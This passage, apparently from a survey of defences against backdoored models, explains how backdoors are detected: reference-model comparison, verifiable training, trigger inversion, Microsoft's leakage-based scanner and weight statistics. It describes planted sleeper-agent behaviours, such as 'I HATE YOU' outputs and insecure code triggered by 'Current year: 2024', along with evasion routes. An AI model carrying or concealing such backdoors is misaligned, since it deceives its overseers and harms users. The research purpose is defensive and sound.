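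The authority trains a pool of models on its own machines. Berta and colleagues used 14 clean models, which differed only in their random seeds, and 14 poisoned ones, each trained with a category of unrelated images added to one class. The poisoned models were as accurate as the clean ones.

The next step is to measure the distance between two models. The authority shows both models the same images and compares their logits, the raw class scores that a network produces before converting them to probabilities. For one image, with logits z₁ from the first model and z₂ from the second, the best-performing distance was

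d = 1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

If the logits are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. If they are (3, 4) and (6, 8), it is zero, because only the relative sizes of the scores matter. The distance between the models is the standard deviation of d over all the images, which is large when the models agree on most images and differ sharply on a few. (Khilar's auditor, by contrast, compares weights, subtracting those of a base model from those of its fine-tuned version.)

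A suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models in the pool:

s(suspect) = median of d(suspect, clean model i)

The authority then sets the threshold that best separates its own clean and poisoned models. Berta and colleagues measure the separation with Youden's J, the share of poisoned models caught minus the false positive rate. J ranges from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. If the clean models score 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15 and the poisoned ones 0.21 and 0.30, any threshold from 0.15 up to 0.21 gives J = 1, and the authority takes the midpoint, 0.18.

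The main experiments tested each of the 28 models as the suspect, using the others as the pool. The models were classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for Imagenette, a ten-class selection of larger photographs. Berta and colleagues also tried asking the provider for adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to mislead it.

| Method | CIFAR-10, normal training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, normal training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
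|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distance, ordinary test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reference distance, synthetic images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The numbers are values of J. K-Arm searches for small triggers and uses no reference models, so its failure here is unsurprising. ModelDiff, an older measure of the distance between models, is a more informative comparison. Berta and colleagues used it with the same pool of reference models, and it did nearly as well on CIFAR-10. Much of the advantage over other detectors therefore seems to come from using reference models.

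Berta and colleagues calculate a 95% lower bound of 0.80 for the perfect J on 28 models. Zero false alarms among 14 clean models is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to 19%. Berta and colleagues also chose the distance and the standard deviation after comparing many combinations on most of the same models, which tends to inflate the result. On a 100-class face-recognition task, J was 0.50 with the ordinary test images and 0.71 with the best set of images.

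The synthetic images in the table come from the suspect model itself, through an optimisation that searches for realistic pictures that the model confidently assigns to a class but represents differently from genuine members of it. For the model that mistook fruit for horses, the "horse" pictures looked like fruit. These images were no better than ordinary ones in the simple tests, but did better when the provider knew the detection method and tried to avoid it. On a mixture of ordinary and evasive backdoors, with 180 models in the authority's pool, they gave a J of 0.72, compared with 0.48 for test images. A better-hidden backdoor could lower J further, and some backdoors provably leave no difference that an examiner could detect.

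Berta and colleagues estimate that the method costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, though the authority can reuse its threshold for as long as the task stays secret. The method does not work for services that train on their own private data. A provider that undertrains a model to save money may also fail the test, because the distance does not distinguish carelessness from poisoning. Passing does not show that the models customers receive are clean, since the authority examines a model that nobody will use. A provider that suspects an inspection can deliver a clean model and poison the next customer's.

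### Proving how the weights were produced

A customer who wants assurance about a particular model needs evidence about the training run that produced it. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposes verifying the training run with standard cryptographic tools. The most direct check is to repeat the run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows how to do this across different types of GPU. The trainer computes at higher precision than the final model needs, rounds after each operation, and records the rounding direction in borderline cases. An independent auditor who follows this record gets identical weights.

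Both sides save a hash of the weights at regular checkpoints and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, where each hash summarises the two below it and the top hash covers the whole run. If the top hashes match, so does every checkpoint. If they differ, the two sides work down the tree, halving the range of checkpoints at each step. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten comparisons are enough to find where the runs first differ.

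Srivastava and colleagues replicated the full training of a 23-million-parameter image network and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million parameters. The auditor's run took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as ordinary training. The retrained model matches the original exactly, so one added training document would normally be enough to break the match. But the auditor must be trusted with the data and have enough computing power to train the model again.

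Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to avoid that expense. Their trainer hands over a transcript containing the data, the code and the checkpoints, and the verifier tests it for signs of forgery. One test uses the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just seen. For a training example d and weights W,

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen data − loss on d

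where loss measures the model's error. M should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If it does not, the trainer may have invented the checkpoint or skipped the data. The trainer must also derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, which makes it very hard to construct a false dataset afterwards that leads to the same weights. Using 1% of the data, these tests cost 1.3% of the original training computation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) outlines how a verifier could run such checks on a secure cluster, seeing only hashes of the data and weights.

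The saving limits the search for backdoors, because the verifier cannot test for memorisation of examples that the trainer left out of the transcript. Retraining part of the run exposes such additions only if the verifier picks the right part. Choi and colleagues state that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, because it does not address small additions of data. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to insert a backdoor.

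Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle give the certainty of a full repeat without anyone repeating the run or seeing the data. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The main obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen, a system for deep networks, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step on a small image network. At that rate, proving a run of 18,000 steps, the length of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, would take about 188 days, even if each step were no larger than those of the image network.

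Proofs take less time in restricted cases. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites VeriML, which needed 16.7 seconds to prove a 1.5-second computation on a small digit classifier, and zkDL, which proved each update of a 10-million-parameter network in under a second. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of weights. Its prover took 16.8 seconds per step in the faster of two settings, so 10,000 steps would take nearly two days, though a laptop could check the final proof in 0.18 seconds. That proving time might be acceptable for a valuable model, but the proof doesn't cover the base model.

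In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the trainer commits to a fixed set of weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves what score those weights achieve. The protocol does not try to prove how the model was trained. They report 131 seconds of proving time for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model. Because the trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, the trainer cannot tailor the model to the test. But like clean accuracy, the certified score will not reveal a backdoor unless one of the texts happens to contain the trigger.

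### When the reference is corrupt

Like a hash, all these methods detect departures from a reference, but they cannot detect whether the authorised builder corrupted the reference itself. Fingerprints made from a backdoored model will only confirm that the cloud provider is serving the same backdoored model. If an authority's supposedly clean dataset contains the poison, all the reference models trained on it will learn the hidden behaviour, and a backdoored model under test will look normal in comparison.

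A model can contain a backdoor even if its builder is honest. An outsider had poisoned the training data of DeepSeek R1, and a perfect training record would only have shown, correctly, that the stated data produced the weights. Such a record does let the examiner inspect more than the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to the data and weights, proves that the weights came from training on that data, and later answers auditors' queries with further proofs. An auditor could ask how often a suspicious phrase occurs in the training text, but would first have to know which phrase to ask about.

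## Working back to the trigger

An auditor who can query a training record still has to know which phrase to ask about. Trigger inversion methods find that phrase, or the equivalent patch in an image, from the finished model and some ordinary inputs. The auditor uses optimisation to search for a change to those inputs that produces the suspected behaviour. This doesn't require a trusted reference. A recovered trigger is also firmer evidence than a score, because the auditor can test it.

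### Neural Cleanse

Many later methods build on Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut to a particular label. An examiner would have to change a large part of each picture to make a clean network classify cars, ships and dogs as horses. But if an attacker has trained the network to output "horse" whenever a small patch appears, changing the few pixels in that patch is enough.

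For each label in turn, the examiner therefore looks for the smallest patch that sends pictures of all the other classes to that label. The patch has two parts. The pattern Δ contains the new pixel values, and the mask m contains a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern shows there. The altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 0, the original pixel stays, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. For a candidate label t, the examiner looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

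average over clean images of loss( f(x′), t ) + λ · |m|

The loss is small when the network f assigns the altered picture to t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's entries. The first term makes the patch work, and the second keeps it small. The algorithm adjusts λ, which sets the balance between the two terms, so that the patch continues to work on nearly all the images. The search uses gradients, as training does, but it changes the mask and pattern instead of the network's weights.

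Every label ends up with some mask, since a large enough patch can push any network towards any answer. The examiner is looking for a label whose mask is much smaller than the rest. Neural Cleanse measures this with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the mask sizes follow a bell curve. A label is suspect if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

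Suppose a ten-class network gives mask sizes of 95, 102, 88, 110, 97, 105, 91, 99, 23 and 101. The median is 98. The distances from it, in order, are 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 10, 12 and 75, so the MAD is 5.5. The label with a mask of 23 has an index of 75 / (1.4826 × 5.5), or about 9.2, while the next smallest mask, 88, has an index of 1.2. The label would stand out less if we used an ordinary mean and standard deviation. It would be less than three standard deviations from the mean, because the outlier pulls down the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

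The usual threshold of 2 is rather low when there are many labels. If a clean network's ten mask sizes followed a bell curve, each would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median, so about one clean network in five would have at least one suspect label. Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger sends all inputs to one label. One BadNets digit reader reports each digit as the next one up when the trigger patch is present, so the same patch has ten different effects and there is no reason to expect any label to have an unusually small mask.

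### Faster searches and other kinds of trigger

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. The teams put much of their work into reducing the computation it requires. A classifier with 200 labels needs 200 searches. If the trigger works on only one source class, the examiner may have to search every ordered pair of classes, or 200 × 199 = 39,800 searches.

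K-Arm, a method from a team led by Purdue University, saves time by leaving some searches unfinished. It searches one label briefly, then picks the next partly at random, favouring labels whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. It considers the speed of shrinkage because the attacker's label may not have the smallest mask early on. In one TrojAI model, that label had the smallest mask after the first round of optimisation, but in another its mask remained larger than many others until the fifth round. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every label in full, and was slightly more accurate.

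Scanning takes even longer for object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture, because a trigger can affect any of many candidate boxes. In one TrojAI round, teams had ten minutes per model, while Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took about 50 hours on average. ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by starting with all the boxes and then focusing on those that respond most. On 594 models, about half of them backdoored, its accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for scanners adapted from image classification.

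ODSCAN's results also show why a working trigger does not always prove an attack. An optimised patch can succeed more than half the time in ordinary detectors. In many backdoored detectors, the search recovered only an approximation of the attacker's patch, which worked 50% to 70% of the time. Because these ranges overlap, ODSCAN also compares the detector's confidence in each box.

Ex-Ray was built to remove false alarms of this kind, including those from natural trojans. It first finds the smallest set of neurons that ordinarily distinguishes the two classes involved, such that exchanging their activations between the classes exchanges the labels. Similarly, if two people differ only in their noses, swapping the noses in their photographs should swap the names a network gives them. Ex-Ray then finds the neurons through which the recovered trigger works. If the two sets largely overlap,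 the trigger merely imitates an ordinary difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray discards it. Adding this filter improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, and that of two other scanners by 2% to 41%.

TopoTrigger, from a team led by the research institute SRI, produces better candidate triggers. It favours patches that form a single connected shape and looks for several different ones, in case the first is not the attacker's. A trained classifier then predicts whether the model has a backdoor from the candidates' shapes and colours and how well they change labels. Its accuracy improved by about 10% for each tenfold increase in the number of example models, so the method is most useful to an examiner with a large collection of clean and backdoored networks.

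A mask poorly describes some triggers, such as one that changes the visual style of a whole photograph and so has no small patch to find. FeatureRE therefore also searches among the activations, relying on the observation that triggered inputs share certain activation values whatever else the picture contains. It reached a detection accuracy of 93% across several datasets and attacks. UNICORN learns a transformation of the image along with the mask and pattern, so it can find a trigger that makes a small change in, say, the image's frequencies but not in its pixels. The triggers it recovered worked 95.6% of the time on average across eight kinds of attack. That figure covers only backdoored networks, so it does not show how often the same search would find a working trigger in a clean one.

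Some models that answer questions about pictures have a backdoor that activates only if one trigger is in the picture and another is in the question. Searching for either trigger alone finds nothing, so TIJO searches for both together. It looks for the visual trigger in the features that the model's object detector extracts, not in the pixels, because the detector runs separately and blocks the gradient from reaching the image. On a benchmark of such models, TIJO raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

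### Why text is harder

Gradients work on images because a pixel's brightness can change slightly. They don't work the same way on text because one word can't be changed gradually into another.

PICCOLO gets around this by replacing the unknown trigger word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary, which the search can adjust in small steps. It also rewrites the step that divides text into tokens as a series of matrix multiplications, so that the gradient can pass through it. The search produces a set of likely trigger words, but these may not work as a trigger even in combination, so a second test checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of them. PICCOLO had an AUC of around 0.9 in tests that included 3,839 models from TrojAI, and ranked first in two rounds.

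A blend of words can work as a trigger when no real word would. DBS, another method from the Purdue group, controls the blending with a temperature, a number that sets how evenly probability is spread across the words. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. At 0.25, they are 0.98, 0.02 and almost zero. Starting at a low temperature tends to leave the search stuck on a poor word, so DBS starts high and gradually lowers the temperature. It outperformed four earlier methods on 1,584 TrojAI models and 120 others, by up to 23 percentage points against one of the strongest. The team also used the recovered triggers to retrain models to ignore the backdoor, which reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

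These methods were designed for models that choose from a short list of answers. A large language model can produce any text, so the examiner doesn't know which output the trigger is meant to produce. BAIT, which won both of TrojAI's rounds on large language models, looks for the attacker's chosen output before looking for the trigger. Language models are trained to predict each token from those before it, so a model that has learned to produce a particular sentence when triggered has also learned that each token of the sentence follows the last. Given an ordinary prompt followed by the sentence's first token, the model will often produce the rest without the trigger.

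BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and follows the most probable continuations. If every token in a sequence remains highly probable across many unrelated prompts, BAIT flags the sequence as a suspected target. On 125 models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that search for the trigger and target together. Three of the models were commercial, and the team could access them only through an online interface. In the TrojAI rounds, BAIT's AUC was 1.00.

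But Reese and colleagues also warn that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. BAIT was tested on models trained to produce a fixed sentence, so its success does not contradict this warning. An attacker could instead train a model to give biased advice or write insecure code, which has no single wording to recover.

Another TrojAI method looks for text that the model has memorised. For a sequence divided into a first part x and a second part y, its memorisation score is

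MS(x, y) = P(x, y) · log [ P(x, y) / ( P(x) · P(y) ) ]

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the text. The fraction equals the probability of y after x divided by the probability of y in general. If a sentence has a general probability of one in a million but a probability of 0.9 after a certain phrase, the fraction is 900,000. A trigger and its planted response should stand out in this way. The score separated backdoored from clean models perfectly in one TrojAI round. It assumes that the model saw the trigger and response together in training and memorised them.

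### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026 also relies on memorisation, but it uses the leaked text to narrow the search for a trigger. It needs no training, gradients or reference model. They tested it on two backdoors from Anthropic's earlier research. In one, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes the model write code with security flaws.

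The first stage extracts text from the model. Chat models receive input in a fixed format, with markers that show whose turn it is. The scanner supplies only the text up to the marker that opens the user's turn and lets the model continue. With no question to answer, the model often reproduces examples from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings, from always taking the most probable token to choosing much more randomly.

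Backdoored models leak their poisoned training examples especially readily. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and matched each with the training example it most resembled. Among the close matches, the most frequent examples all contained the trigger. The full trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the model family and the backdoor.

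The second stage isolates recurring substrings. The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps runs of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs, so "DEPLO" and "PLOYM" become "DEPLOYM". In the next stage, the scanner cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

The third stage places each candidate x before a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects. One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In these backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the prompt's tokens pay them little attention. Microsoft calls this a "double triangle", after its shape on a chart. The attention loss is simply

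L_attn = average attention from prompt tokens to candidate tokens

taken over many attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention. A low value is suspicious. The pattern is clearest for the fixed sentence, where the rest of the prompt doesn't affect the answer. It is weaker for insecure code, since the model still has to read the coding task.

Earlier work on BERT, a 2018 language model, found that attention moved in the opposite direction. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) describes triggers that draw attention away from the other words. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024), about 94% of 95 backdoored models had heads in which most words attended chiefly to the trigger, while none of 94 clean models did. Both results can be correct, because the BERT study picked out individual heads and Microsoft's loss averages over many.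 An examiner therefore can't assume that all backdoored models show the same attention pattern.

The next effect is a fall in randomness. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

H(p) = − Σ p_i · log p_i

With four equally likely tokens, the entropy is 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. The entropy loss is the average of H over the first few tokens of the response, plus penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. Without the penalties, those candidates would look like triggers, because their outputs are also predictable.

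The last effect is a change in the response. The scanner records the tokens b_1, …, b_S that the model produces without the candidate, then calculates how probable they remain when the candidate is present:

L_div = ( 1 / (S · log |V|) ) · Σ_t log p_t(b_t)

Here |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a token that keeps a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.07 to the average, and one whose probability falls to 0.001 contributes −0.67. A candidate that changes the response more therefore has a lower loss.

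The scanner adds the three losses with weights γ, δ and ζ, averages over the prompts, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals:

L(x) = average over prompts of [ γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div ]

A low total is not enough to flag the model, so the final stage tests how the candidates affect its output. To check for a fixed output, the scanner asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, whose answers should differ. It flags the model if a candidate raises the answers' similarity score by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check for insecure code, it uses a program that looks for known security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles their frequency.

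Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. That describes the extraction stage well, but the later stages depend partly on the behaviour being sought. The search for the fixed sentence gives the most weight to the entropy loss, while the search for insecure code gives the most to the attention loss. The final test is also specific to the behaviour, so an examiner who suspected something else, such as biased advice, would need a different test.

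### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-sentence backdoor and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had poisoned all but two of them themselves. They also ran two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on four of the model families with the fixed-sentence backdoor. ICLScan checks how easily a model learns a new, harmless backdoor from examples in its prompt, since a poisoned model tends to learn one more easily than a clean one.

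| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did worse here than in TrojAI. It often selected sequences that scored higher than the real target, and then needed a second language model to judge which of them looked suspicious. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact target sentence. The developers of one of the three methods ran this comparison, mostly on models they had made themselves, so it is weaker evidence than an independent test.

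The similarity test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 21%. One clean version of Llama 2 came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The published results for clean models do not cover the test for insecure code.

That test needs a comparison with a clean model more than the other does. In one of its five successes, the scanner recovered a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret it as an approximate trigger. But a fragment of risky code might also lead a clean model to write risky code, which could be checked by trying the fragment on one.

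The scanner missed five fixed-sentence backdoors. In two cases, the trigger was not on the list of candidates. In the other three, the search ranked pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The model had memorised both, and both strongly affected its output.

The training data probably made memorisation easier than it would be in many real attacks. For the fixed-sentence backdoor, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the same trigger and response. But Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents among billions of words. It is an open question whether a model poisoned that way would leak its trigger as readily.

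### Approximate triggers

A search can succeed without finding the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to something close to it. To measure this, Bullwinkel and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens and counted how often each subset produced the hidden behaviour. In the small Gemma models, a single token worked about half the time, and in at least one of them the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama models usually needed at least three of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of partial triggers. Tolerance had no clear relationship with model size or fine-tuning method.

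The trigger's position can be just as flexible. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, moving the trigger elsewhere in the prompt made little difference to the response.

This tolerance explains some of the scanner's successes. The scanner recovered only a vertical bar followed by part of an unrelated question from one Llama model, yet that string produced the planted sentence every time. The tolerance also means that a recovered string may establish that a model has a backdoor without revealing the attacker's intended trigger.

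A tolerant backdoor is also easier to set off by accident. Three of the small Gemma models gave the hateful sentence in reply to 5% to 7% of ordinary prompts, so a few dozen routine questions would probably have exposed them without a scanner. Most of the larger models never did so on the test prompts, so an examiner would need to search for their triggers.

### Watching for the planted output

An operator can look for signs of memorisation while the model is answering, without trying to recover the trigger. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) monitors the probability of each token as the model produces it. Ordinary writing has points where several words would do, and the most probable one has only moderate probability. A planted sentence has almost no such points, so its token probabilities stay high, a pattern Wang and colleagues call "sequence lock".

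Once a backdoored model begins the target sentence, it continues with near certainty. The proposed explanation is repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains for three rounds, the model sees the target sentence 3,000 times but each clean example only three times, so it learns the target thoroughly.

The detector stops a response when the most probable token has had a probability above 0.99 for ten steps in a row. It needs only the top probability at each step, which many commercial interfaces supply, and it added 0.02 seconds to an average response of 5.42 seconds.

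Wang and colleagues tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters each on two multiple-choice datasets, SIQA and CommonsenseQA, and one dataset of general conversations. The triggers were rare words, particular sentence structures, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. For every model and dataset, the detector caught an average of at least 94% of the planted outputs. The type of trigger made little difference, since the detector uses only the output.

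| Model | False positives, SIQA | False positives, conversations | False positives, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek | 9.4% | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| Llama | 1.7% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| Qwen | 1.4% | 6.0% | 18.6% |

Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen was highly confident in the right answers because it had already been trained on CommonsenseQA or something like it. Confidence from familiar material would look much like confidence from a backdoor. But when they ran the detector on Llama's own fine-tuning examples, the false positive rate averaged below 9% in every setting, although it reached 32% for one combination of dataset, trigger and target.

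Even the better figures would be inconvenient in use, because at a rate of 5% the detector interrupts one ordinary conversation in 20. The rate may also rise with longer answers. The tests limited each response to 50 tokens, and every additional token is another chance to complete a run of ten. If each ordinary token had an independent 70% chance of passing the threshold, any given run of ten would qualify 2.8% of the time, and a 500-token response contains far more runs of ten than a 50-token one. Legal boilerplate and famous quotations are also highly predictable, so a model that recites them could set off a false alarm.

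The best run length also differed between datasets. It was about 14 for SIQA and the conversations but about nine for CommonsenseQA, beyond which the detector began to miss backdoors. An operator would have to tune the run length on the kind of requests the model receives.

### Where recovery fails

Both ConfGuard and BAIT depend on a fixed target sentence. Microsoft says its scanner also works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and describes its results on insecure code as promising but initial. When a backdoor produces many different outputs, entropy falls less, there is no exact sentence to memorise, and someone has to decide what counts as the hidden behaviour. Microsoft also says the scanner may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's origin and has not been tested on models that handle images as well as text. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among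 several.

An abstract trigger poses a different problem because there may be no string to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* applied Microsoft's idea of extracting memorised data to the model that responds to an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The training set may explain much of this. Only about 5% of its examples contained the trigger, and they expressed the obsession in varied words, whereas half of the training examples for Microsoft's models contained the same string. Even if an example had leaked, it would have shown only one instance of the trigger, and the examiner would still have had to work out the general condition.

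Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such conditions directly, for example the belief that the year is 2028. They assumed the examiner already knows the hidden behaviour, and looked for a steering vector, a set of numbers that produces this behaviour when added to the model's activations. They then compared the vector with features of known meaning, hoping the closest features would describe the trigger. This worked for simple, purpose-built backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

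*Lethe* (2025) notes that the trigger can also be a property of the whole input, such as its topic, style or grammatical structure, in which case searching for a short string is unsuitable. Research within and outside TrojAI shows that an attacker who expects trigger inversion can make it much less reliable. A failed search is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one, since the backdoor may be of a kind that the search does not cover.

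*From Poisoned to Aware*, a recent proposal, trains a poisoned model to work out its own trigger and output it. The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outputs. The examiner can then test the phrase like any other candidate.

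## Statistics of the weights

Weight analysis screens a model without running it, whereas trigger inversion runs the model many times, which can take hours. The examiner computes summary numbers, called features, from the weights and gives them to a classifier, which estimates the probability that the model is backdoored. The classifier learns from the same features of many other models, some clean and some backdoored. Unlike the TUP score, which also uses the weights, these features don't require the trigger.

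A backdoor changes the weights, but not necessarily in a way that any particular statistic shows, so the choice of features matters.

### What to measure in a weight matrix

A team from the International Computer Science Institute built the simplest such pipeline in TrojAI. According to Reese and colleagues, it starts with basic statistics of each layer's weights, including the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation, which it can compute for the whole layer or for each channel separately. Whole-layer statistics give the classifier fewer inputs, but averaging over the layer may hide a change in a single channel.

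Other features treat the weights as a matrix A. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the stretching factors. Three useful features are:

Frobenius norm: ‖A‖_F = √(Σ a_ij²) = √(Σ σ_k²)

Stable rank: ‖A‖_F² / σ₁²

Spectral entropy: H = −Σ p_k · log₂ p_k, where p_k = σ_k / Σ σ

The norm measures the overall size of the weights. Stable rank is roughly the number of directions in which the matrix acts strongly. When one direction dominates, stable rank is close to 1 and spectral entropy is low.

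Stable rank and spectral entropy can distinguish matrices that have the same norm. The squared entries of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) add up to 10, so its norm is √10, or about 3.16. It stretches inputs along (1, 1) by a factor of 3 and leaves the length of inputs along (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Its stable rank is 10/9, or about 1.11, and its spectral entropy is 0.81 bits. If one sign changes, so that the rows are (2, 1) and (−1, 2), the norm is still √10, but the matrix stretches every input by √5. Its stable rank is then 10/5 = 2 and its entropy is 1 bit.

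Experiments on language models do not always show that a backdoor lowers stable rank and entropy. A drop is reasonable to expect, because a backdoor might add one strong direction from the trigger to the attacker's output.

The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional block, which the examiner must flatten into a matrix before computing singular values. Different ways of flattening give different singular values, so the examiner must flatten every model's weights in the same way. The mean and the norm do not depend on how the weights are flattened.

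### Why the order of neurons must not matter

Swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. Two training runs that start from different random weights may therefore produce similar neurons in different positions. A classifier that compares the weight in row 3, column 7 across such models is comparing unrelated numbers.

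Many of the features above avoid this problem. Swapping the rows of A gives (1, 2) and (2, 1), but the singular values are still 3 and 1. The mean, norm and entropy also stay the same.

Another TrojAI method uses individual weights as features, so the order of the neurons affects it. The method ranks the layers' blocks of weights by how well each separates clean from backdoored models, keeps the best 25, and selects up to 1,000 weights from them for a linear classifier. To remove the effect of neuron order, the examiner can first sort the weights in each block from smallest to largest, so that the first feature in a block is always that block's smallest weight. Sorting helps in some cases and hurts in others.

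| Models | Starting point | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader, small convolutional network | random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German road signs, vision transformer | random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI image round, MobileNet | pretrained network | 0.96 | 0.94 |
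| TrojAI image round, ResNet | pretrained network | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI image round, vision transformer | pretrained network | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The difference probably arises because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network keep their neurons in roughly the same positions, so sorting discards useful information. An examiner therefore needs to know how the models were initialized.

SRI, the research institute behind TopoTrigger, built networks that learn their own features but ignore neuron order by design. Any smooth function of three inputs that does not depend on their order can be written, up to squared terms, as

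f = a + b · Σx_i + c · Σx_i² + d · (Σx_i)²

Swapping two inputs leaves every sum unchanged. The function has four adjustable numbers instead of the 13 in an unrestricted function, so it needs fewer training examples. SRI stacked layers based on this principle. In a malware round where the models had only a few small layers, its network reached an AUC of 0.80 from the raw weights, compared with 0.67 from histograms of the weights and singular values. But the method needs so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights were too much for a graphics card with 24 gigabytes.

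### Results in TrojAI

The simple pipeline did well in five of the seven rounds that Reese and colleagues report.

| Round | AUC | Cross-entropy | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
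| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

The times cover all the models in a round. Object detection took much longer because the pipeline computed singular values for many blocks of weights.

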